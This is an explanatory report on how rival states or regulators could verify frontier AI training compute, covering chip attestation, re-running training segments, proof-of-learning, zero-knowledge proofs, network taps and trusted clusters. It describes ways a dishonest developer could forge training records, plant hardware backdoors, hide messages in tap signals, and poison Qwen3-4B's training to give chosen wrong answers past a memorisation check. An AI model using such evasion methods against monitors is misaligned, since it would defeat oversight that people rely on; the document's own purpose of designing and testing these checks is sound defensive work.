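Nvidia designs the GPUs, certifies their keys, supplies the reference values and runs a service that checks the results. Anyone who controlled its certification keys could produce valid reports for software that had never run, without owning a chip. An American regulator checking an American company might accept this risk, but the Chinese government would have good reason not to, since Washington could put pressure on Nvidia. Baker and colleagues suggest transferring the authority to approve firmware to the verifier, and having the prover and verifier generate the reference values together. More than one party could also certify each chip's keys. But these measures wouldn't prove that the chip matches its published design.

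The owner's physical control of the machine causes a different problem, because researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial trusted execution environments. Vendors say these products are not designed to withstand such attacks. Gloria Z explains that the products mainly protect against hostile software, and that data centres normally rely on locks and cameras to deter tampering. Lee and colleagues note that Nvidia encrypts the connections between chips against eavesdropping but assumes that the chip packages are secure.

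If the prover owns the data centre, it also controls the locks and cameras, so the verifier would need its own cameras, seals and inspections. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a prover had tampered with 200 of 20,000 chips, a reliable inspection of 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If those 200 chips were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. If the verifier keeps a register of chips and their keys, a key stolen from one chip should let the prover forge reports only for that chip, though a stolen certification key would be much more damaging.

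A chip can also contain flaws that nobody has noticed or that someone planted. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers can correct some flaws with new firmware, but a flaw in the circuits usually lasts as long as the chip, and replacing a generation of AI chips could mean replacing millions. The proposed remedy is to publish the designs, take apart a random sample of finished chips layer by layer, and use an electron microscope to check them against the designs. A modern chip can have 100 layers, so inspectors might examine only the security section.

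Some flaws may escape even this inspection. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, without adding circuitry. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that careful scanning may find even unusual backdoors, but nobody has shown that it would work across a whole AI chip. Simpler security hardware and software would be easier to check. Some open-source programs for isolating virtual machines have tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in Linux. Mathematicians might be able to prove important parts of such a program correct.

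The same technology could also be used for control. If a chip stops working without a current licence, whoever issues licences can shut down somebody else's data centre, though a system used only to verify past work does not need the ability to disable chips. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use these mechanisms for surveillance. Petrie and colleagues would let several states decide jointly on rule changes, and would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. However, their design could also require a firmware update every three months and block chips that missed one, so any state able to withhold approval could threaten to shut the chips down. Baker and colleagues offer a safer option, in which the prover issues its own licences and the verifier only observes.

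### Whether rivals should try to build chips they both trust

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible, although early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. Gloria Z is less certain and thinks the biggest obstacle is that hardware is difficult to audit. She is somewhat optimistic about the market because companies such as Apple and Google already use trusted execution environments to offer private AI services, which gives AI companies their own reasons to pay for part of the work. Open designs for security chips have also reached commercial products such as Chromebooks.

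Other engineers working on AI verification think rival states should stop trying to build advanced chips they both trust. They point out that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades on a similar problem and succeeded only with extremely simple electronics. They propose that each side use hardware it trusts and compare its results with the other's. Both sides would inspect simple parts, such as the splitters that copy light from a fibre-optic cable.

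This argument is strong when the prover is a state that could influence the chip's manufacturer and practise attacks in secret. It is much weaker for ordinary companies, which are unlikely to be able to corrupt Nvidia's keys. Attestation could therefore be useful for companies well before anyone has built a chip that the US and China would both accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might start with methods that are closer to ready, and add on-chip verification later if secure enough chips become available.

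## Re-running parts of the training to check the record

A verifier that doesn't trust data reported by the chips can instead check the prover's training transcript by re-execution, which means repeating parts of the training. Training from the same weights, with the same code and the same data in the same order, should produce nearly the same new weights on another set of chips. The verifier can therefore take two neighbouring checkpoints from the transcript, repeat the training between them, and check whether the result closely matches the second checkpoint. Re-execution needs no new kind of chip, and Scher and Thiergart think it could verify practically every property of a run, because the transcript contains the model's design, settings and data. But it checks only the training the prover has declared, so the verifier still needs compute accounting to rule out undeclared runs.

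### The procedure

Published designs differ in detail, but most follow roughly this order:

1. Before training, the prover commits to its code, settings, data and the order in which the model will read the data. To commit to a file, it publishes the file's hash, which fixes the contents without revealing them.
2. During training, the prover saves checkpoints at regular intervals. Each must include the optimiser state, the running averages that the software uses to size its corrections, because nobody can resume the run accurately without them.
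3. After training, the prover commits to the whole series of checkpoints. It can do this with a Merkle tree, which hashes the checkpoints, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on up to a single value. The prover publishes that value and can later show that any one checkpoint belonged to the series.
4. Only then does a random draw select the segments to check, a segment being the stretch between two checkpoints. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, combine the prover's commitments with a public random number that appears afterwards, so the prover can't predict the draw.
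5. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment, trains on the listed data, and compares its result with the next checkpoint.

The re-run uses the prover's weights and data, so it has to take place on computers that both parties trust.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) requires a transcript to be both faithful and unique. It is faithful if its checkpoints could have come from training on the declared data in the declared way. It is unique if the prover could not have found a different dataset or different settings that would also lead, through valid training, to the same final weights. Re-running segments tests only faithfulness, so passing that test isn't enough. A prover could defeat uniqueness by declaring that its finished model was the random starting point and that no training took place, and re-running would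 not expose this because the record would contain no segments to check.

Uniqueness therefore depends on rules about what counts as an acceptable run. Baker and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring the code to have the usual structure of a training program and the checkpoints to improve in line with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute.

Shorter segments take less compute to repeat but require more storage for checkpoints. If the K2 Team had kept a checkpoint for every 250 steps, its main stage would have had 1,800 segments, and the weights alone would have filled about 1.4 petabytes. One checkpoint for every 5,000 steps needs only 68 terabytes but leaves 90 segments, and repeating any one of them means redoing more than 1% of the main stage. Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover could repeat a long segment on its own cluster and save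 checkpoints more often. The verifier would then need to repeat only some of the shorter pieces.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false segment is about

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and 1% of them are false. As with the tampered chips, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. That takes about 3% of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be 925,000 H100-hours, or nearly 1,300 chips for a month. Routinely repeating whole runs is impractical because, as Choi and colleagues point out, a government that did so would need as much compute for audits as all the developers combined.

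Catching a large lie takes far fewer checks. The dishonest developer in the 20,000-chip example used 4×10²⁵ FLOP on its declared model and claimed 5.4×10²⁵. If it had invented the missing quarter of the segments, ten checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one invented segment.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch a falsehood confined to one segment. A prover might join the beginning of one run to the end of another, hiding whatever the second model had learned before the join. If the record has 10,000 segments, only one is then false, and 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to repeat 9,500 segments. Baker and colleagues therefore favour running tests that need little compute on every segment, and re-executing only the segments that look suspicious and a random sample of the rest.

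### Proof-of-learning

The modern version of this idea began with disputes over ownership. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) was meant to let a developer prove that it had trained a model somebody else had stolen, and to let a company that spread training across other people's computers check the work.

The developer logs the weights every *k* steps, along with the list of data used in each step, signatures of that data, and the training settings. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it. The verifier first uses a statistical test to check whether the starting weights look random. It then measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and re-runs the segments where they moved most. Honest training tends to move the weights only a little at a time, so a crude forgery should show up among the large movements.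 A segment passes if the re-run's final weights are within an agreed distance of the recorded ones.

Many models start from an existing model rather than random weights. For these, Jia and colleagues require a chain of trust, in which the starting weights also have a proof. A proof for Tülu 405B would depend on one for Llama 3.1 405B. Longer chains are also more likely to reject honest work. If each honest proof passes 99% of the time, a chain of three passes about 97% of the time.

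Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from a finished model to a plausible training history takes at least as much computation as training it, but later researchers forged records that passed the original test. One weakness is that the rule for selecting segments is public, so a prover knows that the verifier is unlikely to check small movements. The larger problem for regulation is that the scheme was meant to stop a thief who had less compute than the owner and no access to the true record. A developer hiding a forbidden run has the true record and might willingly spend twice the cost of training to disguise it.

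### Connecting the transcript to the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted proof-of-learning to that opponent. In its proposal, each chip's firmware pauses at random moments and hashes the part of the model in its memory. The moments are random so that the prover can't swap in weights from a permitted run just beforehand. When an inspector later examines the chip and finds a hash, the prover must produce a training transcript that leads to those exact weights. If the prover can't, or if the transcript reveals a forbidden run, the inspector has found a violation.

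The inspector doesn't need to examine every chip. For a run that lasts a year, the number of chip inspections needed during that year is

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q* × *w*)

where *p* is the desired chance of catching the run, *q* is the share of the prover's chips that took part, and *w* is the chance that a participating chip logged a snapshot during the inspection period. With one snapshot every ten days on average and monthly inspections, *w* is 95%. A run of 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP would occupy 314 H100s for a year at peak speed. If the prover has 100,000 chips, *q* is about 0.3%, and a 90% chance of detection takes 771 inspections.

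| Size of run | Prover has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1×10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 243 a year | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP | Too large to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

The assumption that chips run at peak speed is cautious, because at 40% utilisation the run would need 2.5 times as many chips, and about 310 inspections would be enough. But the guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before the run passed the limit is not evidence of a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. The run has to continue long enough past the limit to leave snapshots that show the violation.

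Shavit also calculated how many inspectors worldwide monitoring would need. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to catch training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

This logging is the part of the scheme that could expose an undeclared run, but it doesn't exist yet. The firmware would have to find the weights in memory, though different programs store them in different places, and tell training apart from unrelated work such as climate modelling. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such logging is one to five years away.

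### Cheap tests for every segment

Choi and colleagues supplied a test that needs no retraining. A model predicts text it has just read slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define

memorisation(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. If the prover really trained on the declared data, memorisation of each batch should jump at the next checkpoint. The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the data. With 1% of the data, the new tests cost about 1.3% of the original training compute.

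They tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000, and on published checkpoints from Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

They also tried to make transcripts unique. The prover hashes the entire dataset and uses the result as the seed for the random starting weights and the data order. Changing a single character in the dataset changes both completely. To invent a different dataset afterwards, a prover would have to find one whose hash happens to give an order that fits the checkpoints it already has.

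Together with the older checks, these tests cover several kinds of forged record:

| What is false | Check that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Checkpoints that the prover made up or blended from real ones | Memorisation test: the model shows no fresh memory of the data it supposedly just read |
| Two runs presented as one | The weights change unusually far at the join, and memory of earlier data stops abruptly; re-running the join confirms it |
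| Extra data that the prover didn't declare | Re-running the segment; an unusually large change in the weights shows where to look |
| Declared data that the prover never used | Memorisation test, which estimates the largest share the prover could have skipped; re-running confirms it |
| Starting weights or a data order chosen to produce a particular result | Seed computed from the hash of the dataset |
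| One long run reported as several short ones | Every run must start from verifiably random weights or from a model with its own proof |

Extra data is the most awkward case for a compute claim, because it means the developer trained more than it said. The memorisation test can't detect it, since the verifier doesn't have the undeclared data. Choi and colleagues added 50% more text to a single segment in one experiment and 5% computer code in another. Both additions left a visible jump in the weights, and re-running exposed them. A modest addition to a few segments would probably go undetected. Spreading the extra data across the run would make each addition less conspicuous, but a random sample of re-runs should then detect it.

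These are heuristics, and Choi and colleagues say that combinations of forgeries may defeat tests that catch each one separately. Su and colleagues have since tested the memorisation check against a prover that adapts to it. They altered the training of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, so that it would give chosen wrong answers. The attack succeeded in 86% of cases, whether or not the altered run had to pass the memorisation test. This matters a great deal to a customer worried about sabotage, but less for a claim about compute, because the changes were tiny and didn't require a large undeclared run.

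### Why honest re-runs differ

Re-running a segment of training rarely gives exactly the same result, even if the segment was reported honestly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. The largest number in the common 16-bit format is 65,504, and near it the format can only represent numbers that are 32 apart. Adding 65,504, then −65,504, then 1 gives 1. If the chip adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result rounds back to −65,504 and the total is 0.

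The same calculation can give different results on different chips. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two Nvidia chips. The A100 gave 0.0020 and the L40S gave 0, though neither chip was faulty. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) traces such differences to three causes: rounding, the way each chip divides a calculation among its processing units, and small delays in fetching data from memory, which change the order in which results arrive.

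The layout of the cluster can also affect the result. When eight chips share the arithmetic of one layer, their partial results have to be added together, and the standard software doesn't always add them in the same order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, found that on eight linked H100s the usual method stopped giving repeatable results for messages above 128 megabytes. The settings that restored repeatability reduced bandwidth by 64% or 89%. A verifier that has the right chips but divides the model among them differently could therefore get a different result than an honest prover did.

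After thousands of steps these differences can become large. The verifier then has to accept a result that is only close to the recorded one, which gives a dishonest prover some room to falsify the record.

### Removing the differences

The most direct remedy is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that rewrites common operations to control the order across different makes of chip. On a single type of chip, the slowdown seems moderate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s with every source of variation switched off. Steps took 1.6% longer for passages of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer for 4,096 and 8.2% longer for 8,192. The extra time comes mostly from attention, so the slowdown would probably be greater for long documents.

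Srivastava and colleagues let the prover and auditor use different types of chip and stopped the resulting differences in their calculations from spreading. The prover calculates at higher precision than it needs and rounds each intermediate result. Usually both parties round to the same number. When a result falls close to the boundary between two numbers, the prover records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice. With this method, three types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million.

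When correct re-runs produce identical weights, the parties can compare hashes instead of entire checkpoints. If the final hashes disagree, they compare the hashes from halfway through the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run of 450,000 steps, 19 comparisons would identify the disputed step, and a judge would need to repeat only that one. But the auditor has to train the whole model first, which is impractical for the largest runs.

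*Hawkeye* requires nothing from the prover. Badash and colleagues used carefully chosen sums to work out exactly how Nvidia's matrix circuits order, round and store their additions, then wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' bit for bit on matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, across three generations of chip and three number formats. A verifier could use the program to check a disputed calculation without owning the prover's chips. It covers matrix multiplication, which is most of the arithmetic in training, but the order in which thousands of chips combine their results still needs separate control. An ordinary processor is also far too slow to repeat a long segment of a large run.

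### Accepting a measured difference

Su and colleagues instead measure how much honest re-runs differ and use that to set a limit for rejecting a segment. They compare gradients, the corrections to the weights computed from a batch of data, at the end of the prover's segment and at the end of the re-run. Before training starts, ten types of GPU from Nvidia and AMD repeat some honest segments. The limit is three times the range of differences they produce, which leaves a safety margin. It applies to the whole distribution of differences, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights.

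The attacks tested were dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating at lower precision than declared, and altering the data. The verifier caught every instance in the segments it re-ran. It also caught the attack on Qwen3-4B that the memorisation test had missed. The single-distance comparison from proof-of-learning did much worse as segments grew longer, and with 2,000 steps between checkpoints it missed the same attack every time.

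The overhead was reasonable. Five verifiers, each re-running the same 5% of the segments, added 14.3% to the total computation. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes. However, those figures are for training 25 million of the model's weights on one consumer GPU. Su and colleagues also accept that the limit may not hold after a substantial change to the model, software or hardware, and their audits do not keep the data private.

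False alarms matter even at this low rate. Before Su and colleagues widened the limit, up to 0.43% of honest segments failed. At that rate, an honest prover facing 300 independent checks would have a 73% chance of failing at least one. When they reused the wider limit on different data, settings and chips, an average of 0.055% of honest segments failed, which still gives a 15% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. A failed check should therefore lead to another re-run before any accusation.

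### Reinforcement learning

All of these methods work best when the data exists before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own data during training, so the prover can't commit to the data or its order in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit left the problem open.

One possible solution is to commit to the random seeds instead. A model generates each word partly at random, but the same weights, question and seed should always produce the same answer. The verifier could then regenerate a sample of the answers to confirm that they came from the declared model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers. If another model scores the answers, it needs a verified training record too.

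Rounding causes more trouble here than in ordinary training. If a tiny numerical difference changes one word of an answer, everything after that word may change, and the two parties are then training on different data. The verifier could avoid this by accepting the stored answers and re-running only the weight updates. But in a run like Beam's, where most of the chips were generating answers, most of the compute would then go unchecked.

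### Proofs that reveal nothing

Re-execution requires the prover to let somebody, or at least a trusted machine, handle its model and data. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement, because this cryptographic method lets the prover show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs.

The prover rewrites the calculation as a very large set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The verifier then tests the equations at random points. One wrong value makes the test fail at almost every point, so a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. Checking a proof often takes less than a second, but producing one takes far longer than the original calculation.

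According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), early systems could prove only sampled steps for very simple models. That paper presents a proof for LoRA, which trains only a few added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes a similar approach and reports about 17 seconds of proving per step, or 31 seconds with twice as many added weights. The final proof for a full run is 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in 0.18 seconds.

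If each of those 17-second steps covers one passage of 2,048 tokens, one machine would need about 4,000 years to prove the 15.1 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's main stage at the same rate. The proof would still cover only a small set of added weights.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every step of a large model's training with current techniques, so they have the developer prove a finished checkpoint's score on test questions instead. The developer commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the questions, which prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test. Because the proof covers only the finished checkpoint, the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training took. This also means the proof can't support a claim about training compute, since a model trained with ten times the declared FLOP would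 pass just as easily.

### The 2026 blueprint

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that proofs of full-scale training are nevertheless possible. Their design, published in June 2026, avoids proving the entire calculation. The chips hash six intermediate results per layer while training normally. Devices on the network cables keep an independent record of the traffic between servers. When the verifier challenges a step, the prover repeats it on its own chips and produces a zero-knowledge proof for a random sample of the results. The verifier never sees the model or the data.

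The sampling formula is the same as for segments. If 1% of the numbers in a table of results are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses all of them with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.1% are wrong, reaching the same probability requires a sample of 46,052.

| Work | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaizen (2024), as Liang and colleagues report it | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
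| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA training step | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The main operations needed to score a finished checkpoint | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled results from one full training step | 405 billion weights | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs (projected) |

They estimate that verification would add about 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Baker and colleagues had earlier estimated the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at around 500,000 times the cost of training. Most of the new figure is the 1.6–8.2% for making the chips' results repeatable, which they measured on only eight chips, using a model with 7 billion weights. They estimate another 0.5–1.5% for hashing. A programme of more than 10,000 challenges, mostly small ones, would cost about $326,000. These proof costs assume certain proving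 speeds and 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, though the real number of equations could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

A check limited to compute would be cheaper still. If a developer trains on *a* times as much data as it declared, the chance that *m* random checks of the input data expose it is

1 − *a*^(−*m*)

Seven checks would have a 99% chance of catching a developer that had doubled its data. Catching one that had used 10% extra data with the same probability would take 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a compute-only audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

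The design has thirteen listed open problems. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or mixtures of experts, which rules out DeepSeek-V3 and Beam. The network devices can't monitor traffic inside a server. No one knows how to tell some kinds of cheating from hardware faults, which may produce a wrong number without warning 100 to 1,000 times in a run of 10 million GPU-hours.

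The greatest risk is the backward pass, the part of each step that works out the corrections. Nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model using the chips' own arithmetic. The first goal is to do so for a model with just a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to have a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, by mid-2029. They say they would have to redesign the protocol if proving the backward pass turns out to be fundamentally impossible.

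## Checking from outside the chip with network taps and a trusted cluster

A re-run can show that the declared training would have produced the declared checkpoints, but the verifier still relies on records the prover wrote. Network taps give the verifier an independent record. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, and their output has to leave the building before anyone can use it elsewhere, so a verifier that monitors the cables can learn a good deal about chips it doesn't trust.

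*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how this could work between rival states. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It assumes that each government may be colluding with every company in its country. The system would work with existing AI chips, and Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

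### Following one answer

Suppose a user sends a question to a model on a monitored group of servers, and a single fibre link is the only way for data to get in or out. The model's answer then goes through these steps:

1. An optical splitter, made by fusing two strands of glass, diverts part of the light that carries the answer to the tap. The rest continues towards the user.
2. The tap collects a fixed number of packets, the small chunks in which data crosses a network, and hashes their contents. Its circuits do only this. They run no software and don't distinguish a chat from a file transfer.
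3. The hash travels to the verifier over another fibre. A splitter gives the prover a copy, and the prover recomputes the hash from its own data to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the traffic, or the means to regenerate it exactly. It also writes a manifest, which lists the hashes that belong to each question, answer or file.
5. At any later date, the verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice into a sealed group of computers on the prover's site, through a link that carries data in only one direction.
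6. The prover gives those computers the matching traffic and the settings of the original computation. They hash the traffic again, reassemble the answer, and run the declared model to see whether it produces the same one. They then check the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both parties. When nothing is wrong, it can simply repeat the hashes that the verifier asked about.

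The verifier has held the hash since the traffic passed, so the prover can't rewrite the record. If the prover has no data that matches the hash, it fails the challenge. If a re-run gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate, because the declared settings may be false or the equipment may be faulty. They also investigate if the sealed computers produce different results from one another, and no result leaves those computers.

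### What each side has to trust

Cankaya's design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Each side uses its own processors, and the other side can check what they send out:

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both | Either side can put them under a microscope or take a random sample to a laboratory |
| Hashing tap | Verifier | The prover recomputes the hashes |
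| Device that forwards the hashes | Prover | A splitter returns the forwarded signal to the verifier's equipment, which compares it with the original |
| Computers in the sealed cluster | Each side relies on its own | Nothing leaves until all the computers agree |

The prover's forwarding device guards against a compromised tap, which could send correct hashes and still hide a message in their timing or in slight changes to the light. The device converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it as new light on its own schedule, which removes both kinds of hidden message.

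This redundancy fails if one flaw affects every computer, so the computers should come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible. Even a state that had practised on a replica would have to defeat every layer at once. It would also have to forge plausible results, because missing hashes would raise suspicion.

Both sides also depend on guards, cameras and inspections, because the prover could bypass even good taps by running one extra cable out of the building.

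### Where to put the tap

The closer a tap is to the chip, the more it can record and the harder it is to install. Baker and colleagues compare taps on individual chips with taps on servers, and Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates costs for the outer levels as a share of the data centre's total cost:

| Where the tap sits | Data rate | What the verifier could learn | Difficulty |
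| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between a chip and its memory or its neighbours | Terabytes a second per tap | Nearly everything the chip does | Manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary hardware |
| Between servers | About 100 gigabytes a second per tap | Corrections and intermediate results that pass between servers | Equipment is more modular; up to about 1.5% of total cost |
| Between racks or larger groups | About 26 terabytes a second for a group of 256 chips | Data shared between groups, but nothing that stays inside one | About 0.2%, with random sampling |
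| On the storage network | Short bursts far above the average | Which datasets and models the servers load, and when they save checkpoints | About 0.3–0.5% |
| At the edge of the data centre | About 40 gigabytes a second for 100,000 chips | Questions, answers and files that enter or leave | About 0.01%, even with 100 times the expected traffic |

Splitters work only on light, and many new racks connect their chips with copper. To tap copper, the verifier would need help from the makers of the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. Leaving the copper untapped is tolerable for a rack of 72 chips like those that trained Beam, because at 40% utilisation one such rack would take about five years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's pods are a much bigger problem. One pod can connect more than 9,000 chips, so taps placed only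 between pods could miss an entire leading training run.

Splitters also weaken the signal they copy. Cankaya infers from Meta's measurements of its own network that diverting even 10% of the light would measurably increase link failures across a large site. Diverting 5% is safer for the prover but gives the tap a fainter signal.

The edge of the data centre is the cheapest place to start. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at that edge that would hash the traffic, overwrite the parts of each packet's header in which a prover could hide a message, and release packets on a fixed schedule. Some header values have to be unpredictable to keep out hackers, but whoever chose them could use them to send signals. The prover and verifier would therefore each commit to a random number before seeing the other's,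 and the gateway would set those values using a combination of the two.

### Why the taps can't record everything

A verifier might prefer to store all the traffic and examine it at leisure. With 1,000 server-level taps, each running at 100 gigabytes a second, one day's recording would come to

1,000 × 100×10⁹ bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6×10¹⁸ bytes

or 8.6 exabytes. Cankaya and colleagues price a 28-terabyte hard drive at about €500. The verifier would fill some 309,000 of them a day, at a cost of €154 million.

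Hashing solves the storage problem for the verifier. If the taps produced one 32-byte hash for every megabyte, the verifier would have to store only about 280 terabytes a day. But a hash is useless unless the prover can later produce the data behind it, so the prover would still need to keep all of the day's 8.6 exabytes or regenerate them bit for bit.

Sampling reduces the burden on both sides. If the taps captured 0.01% of the traffic in the example, they would collect about 860 terabytes a day, which the taps could store. Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every link between groups of chips, then using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the hashing equipment. The prover can't predict which link comes next. Even a brief sample is distinctive, because one set of corrections depends on a whole batch of training data. Cankaya estimates that the equipment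 would cost about $25,000 for a group of 256 chips that costs $12 million.

Recording all traffic at the edge of the data centre is affordable. If 100,000 chips did nothing but answer questions, the prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on drives costing roughly €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues put this at under 1% of the cost of a data centre that size. Their estimate is an upper limit because they assume every token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper.

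### The trusted cluster

The sealed computers are a form of trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both prover and verifier have secured. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the prover controls the room and can block radio signals, supervise the operators and check what they take out. Cankaya would instead install at least three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party. The cluster might fill only three racks. Keeping it on the prover's site means that confidential data never has to leave, even encrypted.

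The cluster needs fast AI chips to repeat the prover's work, and these may have backdoors. Cankaya's solution is to put a small, simple computer in charge of them. This computer gives the fast chips the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claimed, so a corrupted chip can't just copy it. The small computer then compares the chips' output with the claimed one itself.

The cluster can examine only a sample, but the sample doesn't have to grow with the data centre. After 3,000 checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. If each record represents the same amount of work, 0.1% is the output of about 200 chips in a fleet of 200,000. Like re-execution, these checks don't cover work that left no record.

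Checking some rules, such as a ban on using AI for fraud, also requires judgement. An AI inspector could make these judgements by reading the samples inside the cluster. Cankaya cites an existing system whose AI auditor can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits of information. Nuclear inspectors have limited the output in the same way with a system called CIVET, which analysed radiation readings from warheads and showed only whether a warhead had passed.

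Two bits can't contain a model's weights, but they could reveal whether the prover had used a particular training method. A verifier could also cheat by deliberately making its computer report false disagreements. Each one can signal one bit, so the agreed allowance for faults has to cover them too.

### Wiping the memory

After an examination, the cluster's memory may still contain the prover's weights and its users' conversations. Cankaya describes a way to wipe the memory without relying on the machine's own report. The checker fills the entire memory with random numbers, which can't be compressed, and then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen positions. A machine that kept any other data wouldn't have room for all the numbers. As with sampled training segments, if 1% are missing, a few hundred requests are very likely to reveal it.

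A machine could store the missing numbers elsewhere and fetch them on request, but fetching them takes longer. Reading from local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while reaching another server takes one or two microseconds and reading from a fast solid-state drive takes at least three. Wiping the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their drives would take hours.

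The same test could interrupt a hidden training run on the prover's own servers. The run would lose its progress unless the prover had already copied a checkpoint outside the wiped machines. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's, and solid-state drives may have spare capacity that the wipe doesn't reach.

### What engineers have built

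Most of the parts exist. Deutsche Börse uses 60 specialised network devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, partly because regulators require reliable records from traders who may have something to hide. Researchers at Rice University have built a high-speed device that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing, though it is designed for a single owner who trusts it. Nobody has built a version with the fixed circuits that Cankaya wants for a treaty.

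The complete system is much less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated their gateway in software, where it ran at about 39 megabits a second. The 100,000-chip data centre in their example would need roughly 8,000 times that speed. They expect a small hardware demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200s comes closest to a working combination of taps and re-runs. It uses DiFR, a statistical test of whether a declared model produced a given answer. The company is also working on packet hashing, tap design and memory wipes. Its announcement, written after the AI developers' appeal of 28 July 2026, describes the pilot as still under construction and does not report detection rates or false alarms. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for an inference-only tap, Amodo has graded 17 pieces of engineering the approach needs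 and counts only four as active.

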